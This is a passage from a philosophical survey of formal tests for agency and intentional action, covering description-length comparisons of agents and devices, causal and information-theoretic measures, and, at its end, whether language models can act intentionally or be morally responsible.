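Orseau and colleagues treat the choice of stance as a problem in probability. They ignore the design stance and compare only two kinds of description. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a system that we describe by its goal, assuming it usually takes the best actions to reach that goal. The same system can have both descriptions. For example, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reacts to each position without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, but its description as an agent, "it wants to win", is very short.

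The idea was tested in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and an observer has to judge from its moves whether it is an agent or a device.

As a device, the triangle can respond only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are four possible moves and six kinds of cell, so it can be in 24 situations. A rulebook that gives one move for each situation can take 4²⁴ forms, or about 280 trillion. Orseau and colleagues combine all these rulebooks, including versions that sometimes make errors, into a weighted average that they call a mixture. The mixture amounts to a simple way of learning. If the triangle has been in a situation n times before and made a particular move k of those times, the probability of that move is

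(k + 1) / (n + 4)

This is 1/4 at first, and if the triangle always makes the same move, it rises to 2/5, 3/6 and so on.

The agent mixture works backwards from behaviour to goals, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. For each balloon, the observer calculates the best moves from every cell. The observer then supposes that the triangle makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose that a triangle takes 20 steps towards a balloon, with a single best move each time, and never makes a mistake. The average is

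∫₀¹ (1 − ε)²⁰ dε = 1/21

Each of the four balloons is equally likely to be the goal, so the agent mixture gives this path a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84.

Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, −ln P, where P is the probability that a mixture assigns to the observed moves. A lower figure means a better description. Dividing the figure by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it into bits. For the 20-step path, the agent mixture's figure is at most ln 84 ≈ 4.4. Listing the 20 moves one by one would give a figure of 20 × ln 4 ≈ 27.7.

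If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = 1 / (1 + e^−(D − A))

where D is the device's figure and A is the agent's.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Taking a long route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
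| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

A triangle that circles a two-by-two square in open space for 25 steps meets only four situations, six or seven times each. By a rough calculation, the learning rule gives this behaviour a negative log-probability of about 18.1, close to the 18.01 that Orseau and colleagues report.

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, D − A = 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so

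P(agent | moves) = 1 / (1 + e^−6.85) ≈ 0.999

The triangle on the long route still counts as an agent, although it took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon it was heading for is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

The random walk has the longest description, partly because it has 100 steps. It also needs a longer description per step than circling or the long route, even when each is described in the way that suits it better. Its device figure of 141.64 is about 204 bits, whereas listing 100 moves takes 200. Neither the agent nor the device description compresses the walk, so by Dennett's standard neither captures a pattern. The probability that the random walker is an agent is 1 / (1 + e^2.47) ≈ 0.08. The device gets the remaining 92% only because the model allows no third option.

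No level of complexity separates the agents from the devices. Ranked from least to most complex by the better description of each, the five behaviours are those of an agent, a device, a device, an agent and a device. The most complex behaviour is that of the random walker, which is a device.

The results depend on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but the agents in their model can only have balloons as goals. They answer that the behaviour stops looking like an agent's once we know the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare this rule with a goal of avoiding walls.

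A high probability of being an agent is also weak evidence of intentional action, because a short route-finding program could steer the triangle to its balloon. The calculation uses only behaviour, so it would give Block's lookup-table robot the same score as the person whose behaviour the robot copies.

### Changing goals

People often give up one goal for another, which can make sensible behaviour look erratic. In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching it. Describing the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal fits this path very poorly, with a figure of 92.14 against 64.49 for describing it as a device.

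Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. This lowered the agent's figure to 30.30. Because the observer now considered a wider range of agents, the triangle's same path changed from almost certainly a device's to almost certainly an agent's.

Each switch of goal carries a penalty, because otherwise an observer could explain any path by inventing a new goal for every step. The penalty for a switch at step t is about ln(t + 1) + ln 4, where ln 4 is for specifying one of the four balloons. At step 30 this is about 4.8, whereas the penalty for listing one move is only ln 4 ≈ 1.4. A single switch therefore lowers the total penalty if it explains dozens of later moves, but switching at every step gives a higher total than listing the moves without any explanation. If the goal never changes, allowing for switches adds only a small penalty,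 at most ln(t + 1) after t steps.

### Observers with unlimited computing power

The devices in the grid world store only one move and detect only one cell ahead. Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who allows for every device that a computer program could describe, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. This weighting is a version of a universal prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

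The agent's advantage then has a limit. Among all those programs is one that contains a goal and a planning procedure, works out the best action and takes it. It turns inputs into outputs, so it counts as a device. Writing K for description length,

K(device description) ≤ K(agent description) + K(planner) + c

where c is a small constant. Calling the system an agent can therefore save at most about the length of the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can still reach about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, but they can't go on rising however long we watch.

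A similar argument works in the other direction if the observer also allows every computable goal. We can describe any deterministic device as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what that device does. The length of this description is the length of the device's program plus another constant. For deterministic behaviour, then, an observer with unlimited computing power would find that the lengths of the two descriptions never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. This result is a formal counterpart of Nozick's Martians and gives his objection some force.

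We can make the difference matter more by penalising computing time as well as length, as in the "speed prior" that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. A device that has to plan its way to a goal then receives a large penalty. But an agent description isn't penalised for the computation needed to find the best actions, so Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may now look like an agent. They suggest compensating by reducing the weight of a goal of ℓ bits from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. This might work, but doubling the exponent is a modelling choice, and a different penalty could change the classification in close cases.

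### Can we read anything as an agent?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least one consistent interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs. They assume that we know how the system would respond to any series of inputs. An interpretation describes an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes, and an event in that environment that counts as success. The interpretation is consistent if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

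Some interpretations of a system as an agent are trivial. If success is certain whatever happens, every behaviour is as good as any other, so even a coin-tossing machine counts as a perfectly rational agent. For deterministic systems, McGregor and colleagues prove the stronger result that each one is the only best solution to some problem, because we can always suppose that it believes it will lose all hope of success if it does anything else. For example, we could suppose that a falling stone believes this about doing anything other than falling.

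In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether Orseau and colleagues' approach could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. They call their result, in a sense, "a 'no-go theorem'", since finding behaviour that is optimal for some goal is not enough to identify an agent.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because Orseau and colleagues already accept that every physical system has both kinds of description, and they compare how much information each one requires. The stone's belief requires a lot, because specifying it means describing the stone's whole path. But the theorem does show that distinguishing agents from devices takes a preference for simple goals, since the existence of a goal is not enough. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework lacks such a preference and cannot identify which interpretation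 is most useful. They suspect that this depends on the limits on an agent's memory and computing power.

"Agents and Devices" also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an agent succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Because the agent only needs to succeed once, it should always choose B. We could say that it believes it is in Y, or that it is 90% sure it is in X but doesn't care about succeeding twice. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour.

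Another limitation, even more important for intentional action, is that this framework treats beliefs as the same if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. It cannot distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Davidson's theory needs finer distinctions. If turning on the light and alerting the burglar always happened together, the framework could not represent the difference between aiming at one and aiming at the other.

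Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine the system's internal states instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must choose actions without seeing the full state of its environment. In their definition, the system's internal states must represent beliefs about that hidden state. The system must update these beliefs by Bayes' rule with each new input and always take the best action given them.

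One of their examples is a machine that stores a single number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula changes m after each input. If m is 0 and the input is 1, for instance, the new m is 0.25. We can interpret m as the machine's confidence that something hidden is in condition A and not condition B. When m is 0, the machine is certain of B. In the matching decision problem, output 1 then leads to either condition with equal probability, and input 1 follows with probability 1/5 in condition A and 3/5 in condition B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should now be

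(½ × ⅕) / (½ × ⅕ + ½ × ⅗) = ¼

which is exactly the number the machine has stored. Biehl and Virgo would count the machine, together with this interpretation, as an agent.

This standard is stricter than matching behaviour, since the internal states must also play a particular role. But that role can be very simple, and the hidden conditions do not have to exist. The machine could sit on a bench receiving random inputs and still count as a rational agent in an imaginary world. The definition is too strict in another respect, because it requires exact Bayesian reasoning, which people rarely manage. Biehl and Virgo offer it only as one example of a formal definition and do not claim that all agents are rational. They also do not deny that there is a line between agents and non-agents, though McGregor and colleagues doubt it.

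### What if actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposes a causal test for agency. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. We can therefore look for agents by experiment instead of comparing the lengths of descriptions.

Suppose we swap the triangle's controls in the grid world, so that choosing "left" moves it right. If the triangle wants the balloon and can learn what its choices now do, it will start choosing the opposite direction, but if it only follows a rule about what is in front of it, it will keep following that rule wherever it ends up.

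The same experiment counts against treating the thermostat as an agent. If we connect its switch to a cooler, it still closes the switch when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. A cruise control with a reversed throttle would go wrong in the same way. An ordinary cruise control passed the counterfactual part of Sehon's test because it responds correctly to changes in the car's speed. Kenton and colleagues' test is harder to pass because it changes the effects of the system's own responses.

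People can also fail this test for a while. Someone presses a light switch on purpose even if a mouse has chewed through the wire, and may press it several times before giving up. The test therefore has to give the system a chance to discover the change, through learning or retraining.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how long a period we consider. Biehl and Virgo note that Kenton and colleagues' definition takes into account the process that created a system. If we include the thermostat's manufacturer, the result changes, because an engineer who knew that the switch controlled a cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The adaptation then seems to belong to the engineer, or to the engineer and thermostat together.

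A system does not need to be very complex to pass the causal test. An engineer could add a few lines to the thermostat's program so that it reverses its rule if closing the switch makes the error larger. The thermostat would then adapt to the effects of its actions, though few people would say that it heats the room on purpose. A machine that plays a recording of a billion coin tosses fails the test however we rewire its output. The test therefore detects something that complexity measures miss and that intentional action seems to require, but passing it is not sufficient for intention.

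### Degrees of goal-directedness

More recent work measures how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two classes. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. One way is to choose a policy completely at random. The other is to choose some rewards at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best for obtaining them. Their measure is

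G = P(policy | chosen for rewards) / P(policy | chosen at random)

If the two ways of choosing a policy are equally likely beforehand, G equals p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that someone chose the policy for rewards. Xu and Rivera train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, to estimate p. An estimate of 0.8 gives G = 4.

The test used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. In every state, at least one action left the system where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. A random policy does so in at least a quarter of states on average, while a reward-seeking policy usually keeps moving until it reaches a state worth staying in. The number of other states a policy could reach also helped tell the two kinds of policy apart.

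These clues work on average but can mislead in particular cases. Someone who wants to spend the whole day in bed may pursue that goal with determination, but their behaviour would look like a random policy that stops unusually often. The measure depends on which rewards the researchers consider typical. Xu and Rivera also prefer "sparse" rewards, which only a few states provide, because a system has to look further ahead to obtain them.

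Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2024, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with some degree of reliability, and the other treats every option as equally likely. The score is how much better the goal-based prediction does. Take a mouse that repeatedly chooses between two paths, one of which leads to cheese. If it always takes the path to the cheese, the score is 1 bit per choice. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is

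0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

If the mouse chooses evenly, the score is 0. As the score falls, the entropy of its choices rises, from 0 bits when it always finds the cheese to 1 bit when it chooses evenly. In this example, the most goal-directed behaviour is also the least complex by that measure.

Low entropy is not enough for a high score, because a mouse that always took the wrong path would be just as predictable. But if we allow every possible goal, including the goal of taking the wrong path, any deterministic behaviour gets the highest score. McGregor and colleagues identified this problem, and a numerical scale does not remove it. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues avoided the problem for language models by giving each model a goal and measuring how fully it used its abilities to pursue that goal.

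### Frames of reference

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They consider four properties that philosophers and biologists have proposed as essential to agency: individuality, activity and norms, which appear in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, and the ability to adapt. They argue that each depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which goals to take seriously.

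A thermostat, for example, adapts to a change in what its switch does only if we count its manufacturer as part of the system, and it has a goal only if we accept "keep the temperature close to the setting" as one. But Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute that the boundary of a living cell depends on our description, because the cell builds its own membrane whether or not anyone observes it.

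Agency can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at walking pace relative to the train and much faster relative to the ground, and both speeds are objective. Similarly, once Orseau and colleagues fix the goals, the devices and the prior probabilities, anyone who repeats their calculation will get 0.999 for the triangle that goes straight to its balloon. But physicists have equations for converting a speed from one frame to another, and they do not need to decide which frame is correct, whereas nobody has similar equations for agency. When observers disagree about whether a system is an agent, we still need a reason to prefer one set of goals and boundaries, and the length of the resulting descriptions is not enough by itself.

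## Measuring intention from the structure of information

Orseau and colleagues could classify their triangle as an agent or a device only after deciding which goals it might have. Pandžić and colleagues propose a test of intentional action that needs no list of goals. An observer records the events around a system and what the system does, then calculates five quantities from the record: conflict, control, memory, endogeny and complexity. An action is intentional to the extent that it does well on all five together. None of them, including complexity, is meant to be sufficient alone.

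Four of the five draw on the 2008 model by Brass and Haggard. According to *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* (Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu, 2017), what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all are separate components in this model and can be partly independent in the mind and the brain. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019) explain in *From Freedom From to Freedom To* that experiments in this field usually compare two conditions. In one, participants press a button whenever a red dot appears. In the other, they decide for themselves when to press or which button to press. The finger movements are much the same, but they rely on partly different brain circuits. In monkeys, damage to one area can impair self-initiated movements, while damage to another can impair movements in response to a cue.

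### The five measures

Suppose several events E₁, …, Eₙ occur at each step, and the system then takes an action A. Pandžić and colleagues assume that the probabilities linking events and actions stay the same over time. Three of their measures use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces average uncertainty about Y.

Conflict is the uncertainty about the action that remains when we know all the current events:

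H(A | E₁, …, Eₙ)

Someone who chooses tea and coffee equally often in the same circumstances has 1 bit of conflict, while someone who always chooses tea has none. Brass and Haggard hold that possible actions compete most strongly when people choose freely, because the alternatives then have similar levels of activation.

Control is acting against misleading cues. For an action a and an event e, Pandžić and colleagues calculate

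i(a; e) = log₂ [p(a | e) / p(a)]

This value is negative when the event made the action less likely but the action happened anyway. The control score is the sum of these negative values with the sign reversed. In neuroscience, cognitive control is the ability to coordinate thought and action with one's goals, for example by ignoring a 20-dollar bill on the ground and walking on to work. Suppose a commuter sees a bill on one walk in a thousand, stops for half of the bills and never stops for anything else. On a day when the commuter sees a bill and walks on, the value is log₂(0.5 / 0.9995) ≈ −1, so the control score is about 1 bit.

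This measure cannot distinguish perfect self-control from not noticing the bill. A commuter who never stops for money gets a control score of 0 in both cases, because the bill does not make walking on any less likely.

Memory is the information that earlier actions carry about the next one:

I(A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁; Aₙ)

If someone has bought a train ticket and packed a suitcase, we can guess that they will go to the station. Brass and Haggard hold that memory links an intention to the later action, whereas a stimulus can trigger a response directly. Pandžić and colleagues expect habits to tie actions more closely to surroundings, as when a driver sits down and fastens the seat belt.

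Endogeny means that the action comes from the agent and not from an outside trigger. Brass and Haggard found a looser connection to external events in intentional action than in responses to stimuli. Pandžić and colleagues therefore require that, given the previous action, no single event carries much information about the next one:

I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₖ | Aₜ) ≈ 0, for every event Eₖ

Their measure of complexity is synergy, the information about an action that events carry only in combination. They take it from Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, who define it as

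S = I(E₁, …, Eₙ; A) − I∪(E₁, …, Eₙ; A)

The first term is the information that all the events together provide about the action. The second, the union information, is what they provide individually, counting any overlap only once. To find it, Griffith and Koch consider every probability distribution that preserves each individual event's relation to the action, and choose the one in which the events jointly carry the least information about the action. Synergy is thus a measure of contextual complexity, meant to capture Brass and Haggard's "complex contextual patterns".

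### Two switches and a lamp

Many staircases have a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and either one can turn the lamp on or off. Suppose the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", or XOR.

| Lower switch | Upper switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If coin tosses set the switches, all four rows are equally likely. Someone who sees only that the lower switch is up still has to guess whether the lamp is on, with a 50% chance of being right. The same goes for the upper switch. Each switch alone therefore carries 0 bits about the lamp, but the two together settle its state, which is 1 bit. The union information is 0, so

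S = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

This is the highest synergy that anything with two possible states can have, yet simple wiring produces it and the lamp does not light up on purpose. Pandžić and colleagues can accept this because the lamp scores low on their other measures. It has no conflict, since the switches determine its state, and it has no memory or control.

The XOR example also shows that the account requires an unusual pattern. Suppose you take an umbrella only if it is raining and you are going out, and that each is true half the time, independently of the other. This decision combines two facts, as Brass and Haggard would expect, but each fact is also informative alone. If it is dry, for example, you leave the umbrella at home. Knowing whether it is raining removes about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about what you will do, which is not close to 0. Griffith and Koch could only narrow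 the synergy of this kind of rule to between 0.27 and 0.5 bits. A decision that combines high synergy with endogeny has to resemble the staircase lamp more than the umbrella, and few everyday decisions do.

Synergy also depends on which events the observer lists. Griffith and Koch add a third cue to the XOR example that matches the outcome exactly, and the synergy falls from 1 bit to 0. An electrician could produce this result on the staircase by adding an indicator that shows whether the switches are in different positions. Similarly, a driver may slow down because of an amber light, a wet road and a lorry behind. If the observer also lists "it is dangerous to go on", that entry alone may predict the action as well as all the details do. The synergy then disappears and the action fails the endogeny condition, though the driver has done nothing differently.

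Researchers have not agreed on how to measure synergy. A common approach divides the information from several sources into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, two systems with three sources can match in every part and still differ in total information. This result does not refute Griffith and Koch's measure, which is not meant to divide the information completely. But Griffith and Koch had no general formula for the union information, so their measure is hard to calculate when there are many events.

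### Conflict and context compete

Over the same set of events, conflict and the information from context always add up to the entropy of the action:

H(A) = H(A | E₁, …, Eₙ) + I(E₁, …, Eₙ; A)

Synergy can't exceed the last term. If there are k possible actions, H(A) is at most log₂ k, so conflict and synergy can't add up to more than that. With two actions, their total is at most 1 bit. For example, if a fault puts the staircase lamp in the wrong state 11% of the time, it has about 0.5 bits of conflict and 0.5 bits of synergy. With 16 actions, the total can reach 4 bits, so both can be fairly high.

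Pandžić and colleagues require conflict to be "(relatively) high" but give no threshold, so it is unclear whether a choice between two options could qualify. Their formulas leave one way around the limit, because conflict counts only current events, while synergy can include earlier ones. Suppose a lamp lights when the current coin toss differs from the previous one. The current toss alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and the two tosses together carry 1 bit of synergy. The lamp then scores the maximum on both measures, though it has gained only the ability to store one toss.

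### Scores for simple machines

A metronome that alternates between "tick" and "tock" does better than the staircase lamp. Its last sound determines its next one, so it has 1 bit of memory. No outside event predicts the next sound, so the metronome passes the endogeny test. That also gives it 1 bit of conflict, since the conflict formula ignores earlier actions.

The table gives the results for this metronome and three other machines. The vending machine receives a coin at half of the steps, chosen at random, and jams on one coin in ten.

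| Machine | Conflict (bits) | Control (bits) | Memory (bits) | Endogeny | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 1 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 0 |
| Metronome | 1 | 0 | 1 | Passes | 0 |
| Staircase lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 1 |
| Vending machine | 0.23 | 2.5 when it jams | 0 | Fails | 0 |

The vending machine's control score comes from its jams. The machine fails to deliver at 55% of all steps, but at only 10% of steps when it has received a coin. Each jam therefore adds −log₂(0.1 / 0.55) ≈ 2.5 bits to the score, as if the machine had resisted a strong temptation to deliver.

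No machine in the table meets all five conditions, but a box of simple machines can. One such box contains a coin-tosser, a metronome, a staircase lamp and a few buzzers. Each buzzer responds half the time to its own signal, which arrives at one step in a thousand. If we treat everything the box does at one step as a single action, the box has about 2 bits of conflict, 1 bit of memory and 1 bit of synergy. Whenever a signal arrives and its buzzer stays silent, the box also has 1 bit of control, like the commuter who walks past the money. The signals are so rare that each provides on average only about 0.005 bits of information about the action, so the box passes the endogeny test. More coins, more lamps and a metronome with a longer cycle would raise the scores further.

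The five measures together are therefore not sufficient for intentional action either, at least as the formulas stand. Pandžić and colleagues could object that they regard the measures as five views of one underlying structure, whereas the parts of the box are unrelated. This objection seems right, but none of the formulas checks whether the scores come from a single process.

### Predictions for artificial agents

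Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested their account on data, but they state the scores they expect for four kinds of artificial agent in simple tasks. A random agent ignores its surroundings, and a reflex agent gives a fixed response to each stimulus. The other two use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A model-free agent comes to prefer actions that have been rewarded before, while a model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and plans ahead.

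| Measure | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Endogeny | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These are predictions rather than measurements, and some do not follow easily from the formulas. The random agent should pass the endogeny test, since no event predicts what it does, yet its expected rating is low. A model-based agent that always takes the single best action would have no conflict if its current surroundings determined which action was best, and no control score if distractions never affected it. The predictions for this agent therefore seem to require a planner that sometimes wavers.

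The expected pattern is still useful to test. If memory, endogeny and synergy all rose as agents planned further ahead, the measures would be tracking something about planning, even if a box of buzzers could imitate it. Pandžić and colleagues also plan to add distracting events to the tasks and to compare the agents with cellular automata, the family of systems that includes the Game of Life.

### Braking at a red light

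Endogeny is hardest to reconcile with intentional responses to a single cue. Suppose a traffic light is red half the time when a driver reaches it, and she brakes if and only if it is red. The light then provides 1 bit of information about whether she brakes, which removes all the uncertainty. She fails the endogeny test completely and scores 0 on conflict, control and synergy. But if we ask her why she braked, she can answer that the light was red and she did not want to hit anyone.

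Some psychologists would accept the low scores. *Goal-Directed Resilience in Training (GRIT)* reports that Herwig and Waszak contrast intentionally pressing a button for a cappuccino with reflexively braking at a red light. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay* argues instead that some actions with a direct external trigger are still self-initiated. Stopping at a yellow light may involve little reflection at the time, so we have to look at how the results of earlier deliberation help to cause the action.

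Haggard, who co-wrote the 2008 model, now also rejects a sharp division between the two kinds of action. In an example from Bonicalzi and Haggard, Mary is driving home and sets off when the light turns green. The light prompts her, but she acts voluntarily, because setting off is part of getting home. They object that calling intentional actions "not externally triggered" only says what they are not. They propose looking at how much of the information needed to act has to come from the agent. If the traffic light is broken, Mary has to combine several sources of information to decide when it is safe to go, so she contributes more than when the light works.

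Pandžić and colleagues could reply that a red light predicts braking only in the right context, since passengers and pedestrians also see red lights and do not brake. Suppose the record also covers the driver's walks, and she is at the wheel only half the times she reaches a light. Her braking now follows the same rule as taking the umbrella, and the light's information about it falls from 1 bit to 0.31. She brakes exactly as before, and comes closer to passing the endogeny test only because the observer recorded more of her week.

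### The agent's boundary and its inner workings

To apply the measures, an observer first has to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. Suppose a phone reminds someone to ring the dentist, and they ring. If the phone is part of the environment, a single external event triggered the call, but if it is part of the person's memory, the call came from within the person. Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for drawing this boundary. They took their endogeny measure from work on autonomy by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, who had acknowledged the same problem in 2008.

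The measures also give identical scores to any two systems whose events and actions have the same probabilities. A person and a lookup-table robot of the kind Block imagined would therefore score as equally intentional if they behaved alike, whatever went on inside them. Pandžić and colleagues chose this behaviourist approach so that they could compare people, animals and machines without assuming that their minds are alike. But it means that Davidson's unnerved climber gets the same scores as one who lets go on purpose, unless the panic shows in the record. Only the control measure applies to a particular action. The other four describe a whole run of behaviour, so they cannot identify a single slip among many deliberate movements.

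### Does intention go with lower entropy?

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, found that behaviour with a higher intention score had lower entropy. Pandžić and colleagues cite this finding, which seems to count against their conflict measure, but the two results are compatible because they concern different entropies.

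Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka used surveillance videos of people walking around the entrance hall of a laboratory in Grenoble. Their intention score was the proportion of video frames in which a person moved further from the starting point. Twelve viewers described what each person intended to do. Asking viewers to rate the strength of the intention had failed in a pilot study, because some gave high ratings to people who were wandering about, explaining that they clearly intended to pass the time. The researchers therefore sorted the descriptions into categories and calculated the entropy of the viewers' answers. Across 11 clips, the correlation between entropy and the intention score was −0.685. A person who walked straight across the hall had a score of 0.86 and an entropy of 0.16, while another person had a score of 0.09 and an entropy of almost 1.

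This entropy measures how much the viewers disagreed, not how unpredictable the walkers were. The finding shows that people agree more about someone's aim when that person moves steadily away from where they started, but not that a direct walk is more intentional than a detour. Another clip, in which a person walked to a cash machine, moved about near it and turned back, scored about 0.4 overall, below the cut-off of 0.5. When the researchers divided the clip into stages, the walk to the machine scored 0.65 and some later stages scored higher.

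A falling stone would score a perfect 1, since it always moves away from its starting point. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka avoid calling this intentional because their model first checks whether the moving thing is capable of intention. Their score helps us detect a purpose in something we already accept as an agent, but we cannot use it to determine what an agent is.

There is better evidence against requiring high conflict. A mouse that always takes the path to the cheese has no entropy in its choices, yet it gets the highest score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Pandžić and colleagues use conflict to show that an agent has alternatives, but conditional entropy measures only how often an agent takes different options in the same circumstances. It would be zero for someone who could lie but always chooses to tell the truth, even though that person acts intentionally.

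### Coherence and work

Burgess (2025), in *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation*, also measures patterns without looking inside the system that produced them, but treats the result as an observer's estimate. He uses "intentionality" for how intended something appears, not for the property of being about something. His estimate depends on the pattern's coherence, which is how it recurs over a stretch of related material, and on the work that went into producing it.

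Burgess argues that entropy is not enough for this purpose. Repeating a message to emphasise it does not increase the information per symbol, but it can show that the sender really means it. Constant repetition, on the other hand, suggests habit or padding, like the word "the" in a book. One of his formulas for a phrase w is

I(w) = W(w) × (1 − e^(−τ/45))

where W is the work of writing the phrase, roughly its length, and τ is the number of sentences since it last appeared. The figure of 45 sentences is his estimate of how long people keep to related ideas. Take "white whale", which has ten letters. If it returns after 5 sentences, it scores 10 × (1 − e^(−5/45)) ≈ 1.1. After 90 sentences it scores about 8.6, because the writer has apparently gone to the trouble of bringing the idea back.

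Burgess applied his methods to *Moby-Dick* and Darwin's *Origin of Species*, among other texts. His program picked out phrases such as "sperm whale" and "struggle for existence" without using any knowledge of English. This is useful for making an index, but it tells us little about whether anyone acted intentionally, because a faulty printer that inserted "white whale" every 90 sentences would get the same score as Melville.

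Burgess accepts much of this. He calls his measure "somewhat ad hoc" and warns that an observer cannot know how much effort an author made. He also allows that a storm can seem aimed at the person it hits, which he interprets as an estimate of the storm's changing effect on the observer, not as a belief that the weather is an agent. He assigns low intentionality to a lazy summer afternoon because nothing distinguishes one moment from the next. Someone who has decided to spend that afternoon lying in the grass is still doing so on purpose, yet the storm would look more intentional by Burgess's standard. His measure therefore concerns observed complexity, while synergy concerns the context that an action depends on.

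## Applying the criteria to language models and AI agents

Burgess's program would index a novel by a language model just as it indexed *Moby-Dick*, and the result would not show whether anyone meant what the novel says. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers call it an AI agent when it has tools for editing files, running programs or searching the web. These systems are complex on most measures, but philosophers disagree about whether they do anything on purpose. They are unusually good test cases because researchers can look inside them, change what they find and run them again.

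### Commitment and responsibility

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for their output. Most of them are transformers, a type of network that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. His argument runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can have commitments is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
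3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So transformers are not morally responsible.

Keshet supports the first premise with two examples. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has taken a stand that they can defend or disown, and we can blame them for it. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not taken a stand.

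The second premise depends on where a state's aboutness comes from. If a person thinks "There is a dog in the yard," the thought is about a dog whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C has derived intentionality, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who made it or use it. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer with a wrong reading has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

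The third premise is unnecessary, since the conclusion follows from the others. The conclusion also concerns responsibility, which requires more than intentional action. A two-year-old can throw a spoon on purpose without being morally responsible for it. We need only part of the fourth premise to show that language models do nothing intentionally. If none of a model's states is really about anything, the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions that could make its behaviour intentional.

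Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these outputs lack literal meaning because literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Their argument runs in the opposite direction from Keshet's, which infers a lack of agency from a lack of meaning. Anyone who accepts both arguments still needs independent support for either the lack of meaning or the lack of intentions.

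### The Chinese room

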